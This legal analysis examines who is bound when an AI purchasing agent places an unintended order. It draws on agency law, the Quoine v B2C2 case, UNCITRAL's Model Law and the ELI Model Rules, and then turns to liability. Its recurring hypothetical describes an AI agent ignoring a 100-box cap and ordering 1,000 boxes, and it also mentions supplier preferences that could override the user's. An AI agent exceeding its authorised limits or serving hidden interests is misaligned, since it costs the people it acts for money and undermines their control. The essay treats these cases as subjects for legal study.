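According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a principal who wants to escape a contract typically argues either that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. With an AI agent, the first argument is correct under the restatement. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes comment e to section 1.04: "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The comment continues: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." But this argument doesn't help the clinic, because if the AI agent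 is only the clinic's instrument, the order is the clinic's own.

The rule exists because a legal agent must be a person, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and owe duties. There are few other requirements. A minor too young to make a binding contract for themselves can still make one for an adult principal, and a company can be a legal agent too. But a program has no rights or duties of its own, and DeMott compares it to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. She sees no difference in agency law between a program malfunction, even one its designer and user did not anticipate, and any other equipment failure.

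Kolt reads "at present" as a sign that better technology could lead to a different rule. He also points out that the restatement cites only one supporting article, by Joseph Sommer in 2000, and omits earlier work that disagreed. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, argues that the drafters had only simple automation in mind. Sommer had described a machine that merely responds to its programming and inputs, and Powell thinks a system that can cope with events nobody planned for is different.

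The wording supports a narrower reading. "At present" qualifies only the statement that programs are instruments, not the statement that they cannot be legal agents. The restatement's definition of a person includes any entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, and engineers cannot confer that capacity. Even if an AI agent became so capable that "instrument" described it poorly, it would not be a person until a legislature or a court made it one.

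### The AI agent as a tool

DeMott's position is attractive in practice because a seller does not have to investigate what instructions a buyer's software received, and a firm that sends software out to buy things has good reason to limit it. Desai and Riedl defend a current version of this position. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to software engineering for remedies. One remedy is the application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program sends requests to another, because an API can refuse a request that breaks a rule. By that reasoning, the clinic should put its cap in the ordering system, which would reject an order for 1,000 boxes, and not only in an instruction that the AI agent has to interpret.

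Critics reply that software, unlike a typewriter, can decide how many gloves to buy. Matthew Scherer argued in 2018, in a passage Kolt quotes, that agency law already allows for legal agents who have intelligence and discretion and who sometimes act directly against their instructions. John Fischer argued in 1997 that a firm that uses a computer the way it would use a human agent should get the same legal treatment as if it had used a human. If a clerk's order does not bind the clinic when the seller knows the clerk has exceeded a limit, it seems odd for the same order to bind the clinic because software placed it.

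Shawn Bayern, a law professor who opposes using agency law here, thinks it "needlessly complicates" cases where algorithms act unexpectedly and introduces ambiguities of its own. Ordinary contract law can also handle these orders when the seller knows that the clinic wants no more than 100 boxes, because the seller cannot then reasonably treat an order for 1,000 as the clinic's agreement. That seems to me a good answer when the cap is visible. When the cap is hidden, the tool theory puts the loss on the user, who may be a small clinic that understands the software far less than the company that sold the software.

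### Agency rules by analogy

Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the fullest case for applying agency law to AI agents in a 2009 article and a 2011 book. They suggest that courts could treat AI agents as "constructive agents", applying agency rules as if the software were a legal agent. According to an essay in Communications of the ACM, this is mainly meant to protect the people who use programs and deal with them, and only secondarily to give programs rights. Ian Kerr argued in 1999 for borrowing the part of agency law that governs dealings with outsiders, which does not depend on the duties between principal and legal agent.

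Recent writers differ on how far agency law applies to AI agents. Kolt uses it to analyse the problems these agents raise but does not argue that it applies to them directly. His example is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment, which does not specify the platform, goods or customers. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, finds that existing agency law lacks adequate tools for AI agents but wants to rework it rather than abandon it. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, treats agency as the orthodox answer in European law. On that view, the clinic is bound only within the powers it gave, subject to apparent authority, so an order for 1,000 boxes could fail.

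Some lawyers object that there is no real relationship to regulate. Anthony Bellia, whom people sometimes list among the supporters of the analogy, wrote in 2001 that giving bots actual authority would produce something "unrecognizable" as a relationship between principal and agent. Software does not consent, and it is hard to tell what an AI agent "reasonably believes" about its instructions. A court could avoid the second problem by asking what a reasonable human buyer would have understood from the same words. The clinic and the seller would then have a workable test, though it would no longer treat the software as a party to a relationship.

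The user also shares control of the AI agent with the developer and the supplier. Lee calls these companies "shadow principals", and *AI Agents are not ready* warns that commercial preferences which conflict with the user's interests can enter at each layer of control. If the supplier had set its software to favour bulk purchases, the order for 1,000 boxes would have gone beyond the clinic's instructions but followed the supplier's. Human legal agents sometimes serve two principals too, and the restatement requires them to disclose this and deal fairly with both. With an AI agent, only the companies behind the software could owe these duties.

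Simon Chesterman's objection is the most serious for the glove seller. Agency law does not make a principal liable for acts beyond actual and apparent authority, so the analogy frees the user from liability just when the AI agent has behaved least predictably. If a human clerk exceeds their authority, the seller can sue the clerk for breach of the implied warranty of authority. An AI agent has no bank account, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that it "cannot pay fines or damages". Chopra and White suggest that the case for agency rules grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous, but greater autonomy also strengthens Chesterman's objection.

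Supporters of the analogy could reply that whoever put the AI agent to work should give the warranty. The clinic would then compensate a seller for an order the clinic had not authorised. This works, but if the seller did not know of the cap, the clinic would pay the same $2,700 that it would lose under the tool theory.

### The AI agent as a legal person

Powell answers the objection that software is not a person by arguing that the law should recognise autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law. He would prefer the law to do this directly, because he thinks personhood should follow from autonomy. His fallback, based on an idea of Bayern's, is for someone to set up a limited liability company, leave it with no human members, and have the software control it. The company already counts as a person, so it can be a legal agent, and the software acts through it. Powell concedes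 that state legislatures could prevent this by amending their company statutes.

Legal personality would let the seller sue the AI agent for breach of warranty, but would not give the agent any money to pay damages. DeMott notes that maritime law already makes ships themselves liable in some cases. That works because a court can seize a ship and sell it. A copy of a software agent is worth little to a creditor, and its user could protect their own assets from losses by leaving the agent without funds.

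A supporter can answer that companies have limited assets too, and that a statute could require each AI agent to carry a minimum fund or insurance. Enough cover would protect the seller, but the clinic, the supplier or the developer would have to pay for it, and a statute could require the same insurance from them directly. In a paper that the law firm Jones Walker summarises, Daniel Gervais and John Nay separate legal status from attribution, which "can operate without status". Powell's moral argument may still interest someone who thinks that autonomous systems deserve recognition for their own sake, but it does not help decide who pays for the gloves.

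### The glove order with a visible and a hidden cap

The four versions below differ in who placed the order and in how the law treats the AI agent. In each, the limit is clearly 100 boxes, and the clinic has not ratified the order.

| Who placed the order | Seller could see the cap | Seller could not see the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Human clerk | The clinic can refuse the extra 900 boxes. The seller has no claim on the clerk. | The clinic pays if its own conduct suggested authority, and can claim from the clerk. If not, the seller can claim from the clerk. |
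| AI agent as tool | The order is the clinic's act, but contract law should stop the seller from relying on it. | The clinic pays. |
| AI agent under agency rules by analogy | The clinic can refuse the extra 900 boxes. | The clinic pays if its own conduct suggested authority. If not, the seller bears the loss. |
| AI agent as legal person | The clinic can refuse the extra 900 boxes. | The same as for the clerk, but a claim on the AI agent is worth only its funds or insurance. |

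All the theories protect the clinic when the seller could see the cap. A seller who could have seen it but didn't look is in a weaker position than one who had no way to check, because a belief in the agent's authority has to be reasonable.

When the cap is hidden, the theories still usually agree if the clinic has an account with the seller and has paid for earlier orders that its AI agent placed. By paying, the clinic suggested that the AI agent had authority, much as Edison's company did when it sent a man out to hire singers. The theories disagree when the seller has never dealt with the clinic. Under the tool theory, the clinic pays. Under the analogy, the seller must point to something the clinic did, and may have only a message from the AI agent and a payment card that worked. A working card is better evidence than an email address, but a court could decide either way on whether it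 shows authority to buy 1,000 boxes. If the card is not enough, the seller bears the loss, because there is no clerk to sue. The tool theory is more predictable here, and a seller can price its goods accordingly.

Technology may make hidden caps rarer. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a system that lets counterparties check an AI agent's authority automatically instead of relying on appearances. Rida describes a European version, in which a digital identity wallet holds a certificate stating that one party may spend up to €100 on behalf of another, and the merchant checks it online. Payment firms are working on similar digital mandates. Once such checks are routine, a seller who skips one will find it harder to claim it reasonably believed the AI agent had authority. The loss would then move from buyers to sellers without any change in the wording of the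 law. A clinic that could have published its cap but did not would also have a weaker complaint.

### The supplier as the legal agent

The debate about whether software can be a legal agent tends to overlook the supplier that runs it, which is a legal person and usually has assets. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, accepts the restatement's view of software and argues that the supplier can hold delegated authority and exceed it. If that is right, and the supplier places the clinic's orders from its own servers, the glove seller could argue that the supplier gave the implied warranty of authority, and the clinic could argue that the supplier broke its duty to follow instructions.

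Wu was writing about a different statute, the US federal law against computer intrusion. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant shops on Amazon for its users. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, because the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The court relied on the assistant's working through the browser on the user's own machine, and left open whether a provider with more control over the software might count as the one gaining access. The decision does not determine who is party to a purchase, but it suggests that courts will look closely at where the software runs and who controls it.

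But agency requires consent and control, and the supplier may have agreed to neither. Paying for a service does not by itself make a customer the provider's principal. In a case that DeMott discusses, a sponsor who had given a website operator $8,000 was not the operator's principal, because their agreement gave the sponsor no right to control the site's content. The clinic has a better argument than the sponsor, because it tells the AI agent what to buy. But a supplier can describe itself in its terms as a seller of software, and courts have not settled how much weight that description deserves when the software does the buying.

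### What the drafted texts leave open

The Model Law on Automated Contracting is compatible with both theories. Its article 7 attributes an order to the person who uses the system, and UNCITRAL's guide explains that this rule does not displace the law of agency. This is easy to apply when a human legal agent uses the AI agent. If a nurse with no power to buy anything connects an AI agent to the clinic's account, agency law still determines whether the nurse could act for the clinic. It is harder to apply when the clinic itself set up the AI agent and the AI agent ignored the cap. A court that treats the AI agent as a tool would have no further question of authority to decide. A court in a country that applies agency rules by analogy could attribute the order to the clinic and then hold that the clinic had not authorised it. Two States could therefore enact identical text and reach opposite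 results.

The official comment to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act leans towards the tool theory. Under section 9, the effect of a record attributed to a person depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law. A judge can therefore consider a cap that was visible to the other party, but the act provides no test for doing so.

The European Law Institute (ELI) calls its approach to consumers' AI agents, which it terms "digital assistants", a tool approach. But its model rules, published in May 2025, contain duties that resemble those of a legal agent. According to the *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), suppliers must address conflicts of interest and warn users if they learn of problematic trading partners. Article 6 requires suppliers to let the consumer confirm a transaction or object to it, or to opt out entirely. Article 22 limits when the assistant's actions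 are attributed to the consumer if they depart from what the consumer could reasonably expect. Sophia Tang, a professor at Wuhan University, called these features "agent-like" at the webinar and questioned whether the approach differed from agency theory.

I think Tang is right about the resemblance, but the duties fall on the supplier, so the law doesn't have to treat software as a person and the user has somebody to sue. As Tang pointed out, the rules may be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. The rules don't help the clinic, because they cover consumers and the clinic is a business.

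Neither of the American bodies appears to be working on the question as of December 2026. The current projects listed in the American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (summer 2026) include no revision of the agency restatement and nothing on AI agents and authority. Members approved a chapter on agency in May 2026, but it is part of the restatement on conflict of laws, which deals with choosing between the laws of different places. The Institute's one project on AI liability draws on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, according to its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

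The Uniform Law Commission's *ULC 2025 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2025) list new committees on trade secrets, genetic privacy and child support for parents of children in foster care, none of which concerns AI agents. The committees the Commission announced in February 2026 don't concern AI agents either. The closest, on deed fraud, is aimed at human impostors.

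## Mistake: when an AI agent does something nobody expected

Suppose the order for 1,000 boxes counts as the clinic's own act, and the clinic can't get out of it by arguing about authority. Its one remaining argument against the seller is that the order was a mistake, because the clinic meant to buy at most 100 boxes. Perhaps the seller should not be able to hold the clinic to the order.

Contract law usually rejects this argument, because a seller cannot see what a buyer intended. Courts hold both sides to what they appear to have agreed. The main exception is for a unilateral mistake, where one party makes an error and the other knows it. A wholesaler who realises that a customer has typed an extra zero cannot keep quiet and ship the goods. But the exception depends on someone noticing the error. If the clinic's AI agent sends an order at two in the morning and the seller's software accepts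 it a second later, nobody at either firm knows about the sale until morning.

### Quoine v B2C2: the facts

The leading decision on mistake in contracts made by programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded as a market-maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other traders always have someone to trade with. Quoine was also the exchange's main market-maker, making about 98 per cent of such trades with a program that took its prices from other exchanges.

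On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update that program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders, and over the next six days the open orders on the exchange ran down. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from Quoine. The exchange's software used the open orders to value their positions. Because so few orders were left, it treated both customers as unable to repay, and on 19 April it closed out their loans by automatically buying ether for them at the best price available.

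B2C2 offered the best available price. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written its software to calculate prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. He included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running if there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the market price.

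Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine had posted a warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that users had not had enough notice of the warning for it to become part of their contract. Quoine's main defence was therefore that its two customers had bought by mistake, so their contracts with B2C2 were invalid.

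Singapore law recognises two kinds of unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Equity, a more flexible body of rules that English courts developed to prevent injustice, covers cases where the other party ought to have known of the mistake but didn't. A court may then set the contract aside, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

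### Why the court looked to the programmer

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. If the law required a person to know of the mistake at that moment, a firm could escape the rules on mistake just by trading through software, and the court wanted to avoid that result. Quoine proposed that the court instead imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the sale, and ask what they would have known and agreed. Four of the five judges rejected this test as artificial, because the parties had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not bargained for a chance to review the terms before each sale.

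The majority looked instead at what the programmer knew. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Such a program does what its author wrote, so the author's knowledge is the best evidence of what the firm knew. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and wrote the program to take advantage of that. The test also covers the time between the programming and the contract, so a trader who discovers that others are making mistakes and leaves the program running to profit from them cannot rely on having been innocent when the code was written.

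Boonen passed this test easily. He had first set the fallback at a very high figure, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the software working and protect B2C2 if something strange happened, and that he thought trades at that price were unlikely. The judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister.

The majority also held that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not fail. They were not mistaken about the price, because the programs had worked as designed. At common law, a contract stands despite a false assumption of that kind, even if the other side knows about it. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, but the court rejected its separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

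### The dissent

The morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority thought the email did not matter because it showed only what he believed after the contracts were made. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, considered it one of the most important documents in the case because it showed that B2C2 recognised the error as soon as a person looked at the trades.

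Mance criticised the trial judge, whose method the majority largely adopted, for assessing the fallback price without considering the state of the market when the trades took place. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades resulted from anything but a gross error. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term, so he relied on equity, which can refuse to undo a sale if an innocent third party has since bought the property. He gave little weight to Quoine's carelessness, because a similar breakdown could happen without any fault, such as if a mouse ate through a cable between the exchange and its pricing program, and the law would have to cover that case too.

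The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, which is valuable because a trader that resells within seconds can lose money if somebody cancels the original purchase. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. But nobody argued in court that these sales were a reason to keep the trades in place, and the majority's test is so strict that it would help few mistaken parties other than those caught in a programmer's deliberate trap.

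### Programs that learn

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge had predicted that the law would develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Quoine* was a good case for examining a programmer's knowledge because one man had written the rule that set the price and could explain in court why.

Nobody writes a rule like that for an AI agent built on a language model, because the developer, the supplier and the user each shape only part of what it does. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the question of whose mental state should count. The developer's engineers know nothing about glove orders, and a court would almost never find that they had foreseen a particular mistake. The user is a more natural candidate. The trial judge in *Quoine*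 contrasted trading software with a kitchen blender, where what counts is the knowledge of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on. Someone who gives instructions to an AI agent is in a similar position, but has much less idea what it will do.

The court's distinction between deterministic and other programs also doesn't quite fit the majority's reasoning, which depends on whether a person foresaw and chose the behaviour. An engineer can set up a language model to give the same answer every time to the same question, which would make it deterministic by the court's definition, yet nobody could have predicted that answer from reading the code. Mance's test avoids this problem because it depends on how the transaction would look to a reasonable trader, whatever software produced it.

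In the glove order, the clinic made the mistake, so a court needs to know what the seller knew. If the seller takes orders through an ordinary web shop, it is easy enough to examine what the shop's programmer knew, even though the clinic used an AI agent. This difficulty arises when the seller uses an AI agent too.

### Article 8 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting

In the guide to its Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated systems do. Article 8 is a narrow exception. Once the law has attributed an action to one party under article 7, the other party may not rely on that action if two conditions both hold:

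1. The party to which the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The expectation condition is objective, so a court considers what a party in the clinic's position could reasonably have expected when the system acted, given the type of transaction, the purpose of the contract and the parties' past dealings. During the drafting, participants described an action as unexpected if the party, had it known, would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. An action can be unexpected even if the software worked as designed.

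Information that the supplier gave the clinic about the software may count as well, although UNCITRAL recognises that a user might not understand it. If the supplier's documentation warns that the AI agent sometimes gets quantities wrong, the seller can argue that the clinic should have expected such an error. As these errors become common knowledge, the protection for people who suffer from them may shrink.

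Article 8 is broader than the Singapore rules in some respects. The clinic does not have to show that the seller behaved unconscionably, or that the mistake concerned a term of the contract. A party can use the article to deny that a contract exists, to exclude a particular term, or to defend against a claim that an unexpected message from its system breached the contract.

But article 8 would not clearly have changed the result in *Quoine*. Pulsar could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, so the outcome would have depended on what a reasonable person in B2C2's situation would have known. If that person was watching the trades, B2C2 would lose, as Mance would have held. If the person saw them only the next morning, as Boonen did, B2C2 might keep the bitcoin. Article 8 is also only a default rule, so B2C2 could have argued that the exchange's rule making trades irreversible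 displaced it. Platform rules can also help the mistaken party, because some platforms reverse erroneous trades and article 8(2) preserves such rules.

### Why article 8 is optional

UNCITRAL printed article 8 of the Model Law in square brackets and explained in a footnote that the article is for States that wish to legislate on unexpected actions. A State can therefore enact the rest of the Model Law and leave its courts to apply whatever law of mistake they already have.

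Opponents of Article 8 had a good argument of principle. UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce generally try to apply the same contract law to a sale whether it is made on paper, by email or through software, but Article 8 applies only to automated contracts. If a clerk and an AI agent make the same mistake, the clinic might escape one order and not the other. Some participants thought the article unnecessary, since existing law could deal with unexpected actions, and even harmful if it disturbed basic concepts of national contract law or established trade customs. Supporters replied that it could usefully supplement the law in some countries. Participants also generally recognised that existing rules may be hard to apply to AI systems, because it can be difficult to explain an output or trace it to anyone's intention. Article 8 does little about this, since it contains no presumption in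 favour of either party and leaves the burden of proof to other law.

Because the provision is optional, an unexpected order may bind the buyer in one country but not in another, even if both have enacted the Model Law. Model laws are meant to remove this kind of difference.

### The abandoned rule on state of mind

Article 8 depends on knowledge, but the Model Law has no rule for establishing what a party knows when software acts for it. The drafters considered a proposal, based on academic writing about automated machines, to infer a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use. The majority in *Quoine* took a similar approach.

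The drafters dropped the rule because national laws differ so much on what a party must know or intend, and because the situations are so varied. That is a reasonable ground for leaving a general rule out of a model law, but the omission leaves a gap in article 8. Suppose the seller's AI agent has the clinic's whole order history on file, accepts the order for 1,000 boxes, and alerts nobody. Judges could disagree about whether the seller knew, because its system held the information but none of its staff were aware of it.

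Inferring knowledge from a system's design could also have rewarded carelessness, because a seller whose software compares each order with earlier ones would be more likely to "know" of a mistake than a seller who built no checks. The words "could reasonably be expected to have known" partly solve this, since a court can hold a seller to the checks a sensible business would have had.

### Rules that protect a human's slip

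Two older texts deal instead with errors people make when dealing with a machine. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act applies when the system gives an individual no chance to prevent or correct the error. It protects individuals who promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and have not used or benefited from it. The parties cannot contract out of this rule. Article 14 of the 2005 Convention on electronic communications is similar, but it covers international business contracts, not consumer purchases, and lets a person withdraw only the part of the message that contains the error.

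If a nurse types 1,000 instead of 100 into the seller's website, and the site has no confirmation page, either text could protect the clinic. Neither helps if the clinic's AI agent makes the error, or if the nurse mistypes the number when instructing that agent, because in either case no human made a slip in dealing with the seller's system. UNCITRAL's guide leaves keystroke errors to article 14, so articles 8 and 14 cover separate problems.

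The official comment to the American act describes a case close to the glove order, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own computer system changes the number to 1,000. Section 10 has a special rule for such changes if the parties agreed on a security procedure and only one of them followed it. Without an agreed procedure, the ordinary law of mistake applies. Under the American Law Institute's second restatement of contracts, a buyer can generally avoid a contract for a serious mistake if the seller had reason to know of it, unless the buyer bore the risk of that mistake. The seller would argue that the clinic accepted that risk by letting software do its buying.

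The law protects a nurse who mistypes an order even if the seller didn't know about the mistake, but it protects a clinic whose software makes the same error only if the seller had reason to know. The difference seems justified because a seller can prevent typing errors by adding a confirmation page to its website but cannot repair the clinic's software. An AI agent that has misread its instructions may well confirm the order when asked.

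### The European Law Institute's Model Rules

The European Law Institute took a more protective approach in its rules for consumers, which its Fellows adopted on 15 April 2025. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) describes 25 articles with commentaries, in five chapters that cover general principles, the design of digital assistants, contracts for supplying them, contracts that consumers make through them, and suppliers' liability to third parties. The Institute hopes that legislatures will use the rules to update consumer law.

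The three-year project behind the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* had observers from the European Commission, UNCITRAL, a European consumer organisation and trade associations for retailers. The first stage, which ended in December 2023, produced eight general principles and a review of whether EU consumer law was ready for automated decisions. Slides in the University of Reading's *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law* (2023) already included principles on protecting assistants from manipulation and letting users set the parameters, but listed "unexpected decisions" as part of a "big question" for the next stage.

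The European Law Institute's article 22 limits attribution when an assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The Institute describes it as a critical safeguard when an assistant malfunctions or oversteps. Under article 7(3) of the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a buyer cannot deny attribution solely because an outcome was unexpected, and under article 8 the buyer must also show that the seller knew or should have known that the buyer did not expect it. Article 22 instead depends on the consumer's reasonable expectations, so a consumer can escape a contract even if the trader had no reason to suspect anything.

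Sophia Tang's concern about fairness to traders is strongest in that situation. A trader who receives a normal-looking order from a real account with a valid payment card has done nothing wrong and cannot inspect the assistant. If the consumer can disown the order after the goods have shipped, the trader pays for a fault in software that others chose and supplied.

One reply is that the supplier should ultimately bear the loss. Speakers at the Institute's webinar discussed suppliers as the "best risk avoiders", since they can test and repair the software, and the Model Rules provide for suppliers' liability to third parties. This reply works if the trader can find the supplier and recover from it at reasonable cost, which is doubtful for an order worth a few hundred euros. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official who works on digital law, praised the rules for adding legal certainty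 but warned that some provisions might go too far and burden innovation. Tang made a similar point about suppliers.

Traders in the EU also have less to lose than the objection suggests, because consumers there can already withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Article 22 would matter most where that right does not apply, as with hotel bookings, fresh food and hygiene products the buyer has unsealed. A consumer who confirmed an order under the confirmation model in article 6 would presumably find it hard to claim later that the order was unexpected.

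### Three versions of the glove order

Suppose first that the seller has never dealt with the clinic and often sells 1,000 boxes at a time. The price is normal and the seller cannot see the clinic's limit of 100 boxes. The clinic can probably show that it could not reasonably have expected the order, but nothing should have alerted the seller, so article 8 does not help the clinic. The majority and the dissent in *Quoine* would also leave the clinic bound, because a reasonable trader would see an ordinary sale. The older texts do not cover an error by the clinic's own AI agent.

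Now suppose that the clinic has bought about 100 boxes a month from the same seller for years, and a salesperson notices that the new order is ten times the usual size. The order could be intentional, for example if the clinic is opening a branch or preparing for an epidemic, and ten times the usual quantity is much weaker evidence of a mistake than 250 times the market price. Even so, a sensible salesperson would call to check, and a court could well find that a seller who shipped without asking should have known about the mistake. Article 8 would then protect the clinic. The Singapore common-law rule requires more, because the salesperson must have actually realised that the order was wrong or deliberately ignored an obvious mistake. If only the seller's software held the order history, the majority in *Quoine* would look at what the software's programmer knew and intended, and the clinic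 would probably lose.

In the consumer version, a woman caring for her father at home tells a digital assistant to buy up to 10 boxes. The assistant orders 100 at $9 each, for $900, from a trader who has no reason to suspect an error.

| Rule | Clinic, seller unaware | Clinic, salesperson notices the unusual size | Consumer, trader unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quoine*, majority | Clinic pays | Clinic escapes if the salesperson realised it was a mistake | Consumer pays |
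| *Quoine*, dissent | Clinic pays | Clinic can probably escape | Consumer pays |
| Article 8, if enacted and the parties have not agreed otherwise | Clinic pays | Clinic can probably escape | Consumer pays |
| Section 10 of the American act and article 14 of the Convention | No help, since no human slipped | No help, but the ordinary law of mistake may apply | No help |
| Article 22 of the Model Rules, if enacted | Does not cover businesses | Does not cover businesses | Consumer can probably escape |

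If the clinic succeeds under article 8, it may escape the whole order, not just the 900 boxes it disputes. The article prevents the seller from relying on the AI agent's action, and that action was a single order for 1,000 boxes. In practice the two firms would probably agree on a smaller order.

A clinic that wants to plead mistake also has to act before it treats the gloves as its own, so it should tell the seller at once and leave the boxes unopened. In the original example, the clinic resold 900 boxes for $6 each. Article 8 does not require the clinic to notify the seller, but a court could easily treat the resale as acceptance of the order, just as it could treat it as ratification of a clerk's unauthorised purchase.

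## Liability: who bears the loss

The clinic lost $2,700 on the surplus gloves. If it cannot get out of the order on grounds of authority or mistake, the seller keeps the price and the clinic has to sue someone else to recover its loss. If the clinic does get out of the order, the seller has a similar problem, because it has to take back the surplus boxes and resell them.

Article 7(4) of the Model Law on Automated Contracting preserves any rule of law on "the legal consequences of attributing an action" to a person and adds none of its own, so it does not settle who bears the loss. In its guide, UNCITRAL explains that the Model Law does not affect a user's claim against a third-party provider over the design, commissioning or operation of a system. Commissioning includes configuring, training, testing and tuning, so the Model Law does not affect the clinic's claims over nearly everything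 the supplier and developer did before it typed its instruction.

### The liability principle that UNCITRAL dropped

Delegates to UNCITRAL's working group discussed liability in autumn 2022, using the example of goods that arrive late because an automated system failed. According to UNCITRAL's report of the session, one suggestion was to reverse the burden of proof, or to presume the operator liable, if the operator had not met standards of transparency, explainability and traceability. Under that suggestion, if the supplier counted as the operator of the clinic's AI agent and could not show how an instruction for 100 boxes became an order for 1,000, the supplier would have to prove that it was not to blame. Another suggestion was for the operator to assume the risk of running the system.

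Others replied that causation was a matter of evidence and outside the project. Some urged caution about disturbing settled legal principles, and one early warning was that liability provisions would be hard to write because legal traditions differ so much.

In January 2023 the secretariat nevertheless held an online meeting with the European Law Institute and people who design, operate and use automated systems, and then added a principle on liability to the draft that delegates considered in New York that April. Delegates had one week for this draft and a separate project on contracts for data, according to the International and Comparative Law Research Center's *The Center took part in the 65th session*. The text that the Commission adopted at its July 2024 session has no rule allocating liability. One suggestion at that session was that the guide should say it is not concerned with the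 user's relationship to a provider, developer or operator, and the published guide does so.

Differences between legal traditions probably led to this omission, as they led to the abandonment of the rule on state of mind. The omission is understandable, but it disadvantages buyers, because a State that enacts the Model Law makes it easier for sellers to hold buyers to automated orders without helping those buyers recover their losses from the supplier.

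### Five ways to move a loss

A loss stays with whoever suffers it unless a rule moves it to someone else. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that explains how English private law is likely to treat new technology, has drafted a legal statement on how those rules apply to AI. The law firm HSF Kramer has summarised the draft, on which the Taskforce invited comments until 13 February 2026. It is unclear whether the Taskforce has since issued a final version, and some of its answers may differ from those below.

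The Taskforce defines AI as autonomous technology, meaning technology that can produce outputs nobody determined in advance. It expects the chain of contracts between the businesses involved to be the most important framework in many commercial disputes, so cases that need a separate negligence analysis may be rare.

| Basis | Whom the claimant can sue | What the claimant must prove | Does it reach the clinic's $2,700? |
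|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the supply contract | The other party to the contract | A broken promise that caused the loss | Yes, unless the terms exclude or limit it |
| Negligence | Anyone who owed the claimant a duty of care | Carelessness that caused a foreseeable loss | Rarely, because the loss is purely financial |
| Product defect | Usually the producer | A defect that caused injury or property damage | No |
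| Vicarious liability | Usually an employer | A wrong that an employee committed at work | Only if a human employee was at fault |
| Strict liability | Whoever the particular rule makes responsible | That the rule covers the event | No existing rule fits |

The clinic's obvious route is a claim under the supply contract. A supplier can promise a result, or only reasonable care and skill. In the Taskforce's view, a developer that guarantees a level of accuracy and misses it has broken the contract, however careful it was. But such a guarantee applies to orders on average. If the supplier guarantees that 99 per cent of orders will match the user's instructions, and the clinic's AI agent places 400 orders a year, the agent can get four wrong, possibly including the glove order, without any breach.

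In negligence, a court would consider how the defendant chose the AI model and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Proof is harder than with a human mistake. If records are missing, a court may fill the gap with assumptions, but sometimes nobody could explain the output even with complete records. English courts faced a similar problem when workers with asbestos disease could not prove which exposure had caused it, and they accepted proof that a defendant had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce thinks courts might be able to extend that approach beyond personal injury. A developer could argue that its system learned the harmful behaviour by itself, and that this broke the chain of causation as a natural disaster can. The Taskforce expects courts to be slow to accept this.

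Under product liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. But the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers only death, personal injury and property damage, and in practice only consumers can claim for property damage. The Taskforce doubts that the Act covers software sold on its own. However, the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, plans to review the point, and the EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product. Product liability does not help the clinic, because its gloves are undamaged.

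Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another person's wrong. The Taskforce concludes that the doctrine does not apply to failures of the AI itself, because AI is not a person, though an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. This can make it harder for people harmed by a firm to recover their losses. If a courier on a firm's payroll carelessly breaks a shop window, the firm pays even if it hired and trained the courier well. If the firm's delivery robot breaks the window, the shopkeeper has to show that a person was careless or that the robot was defective.

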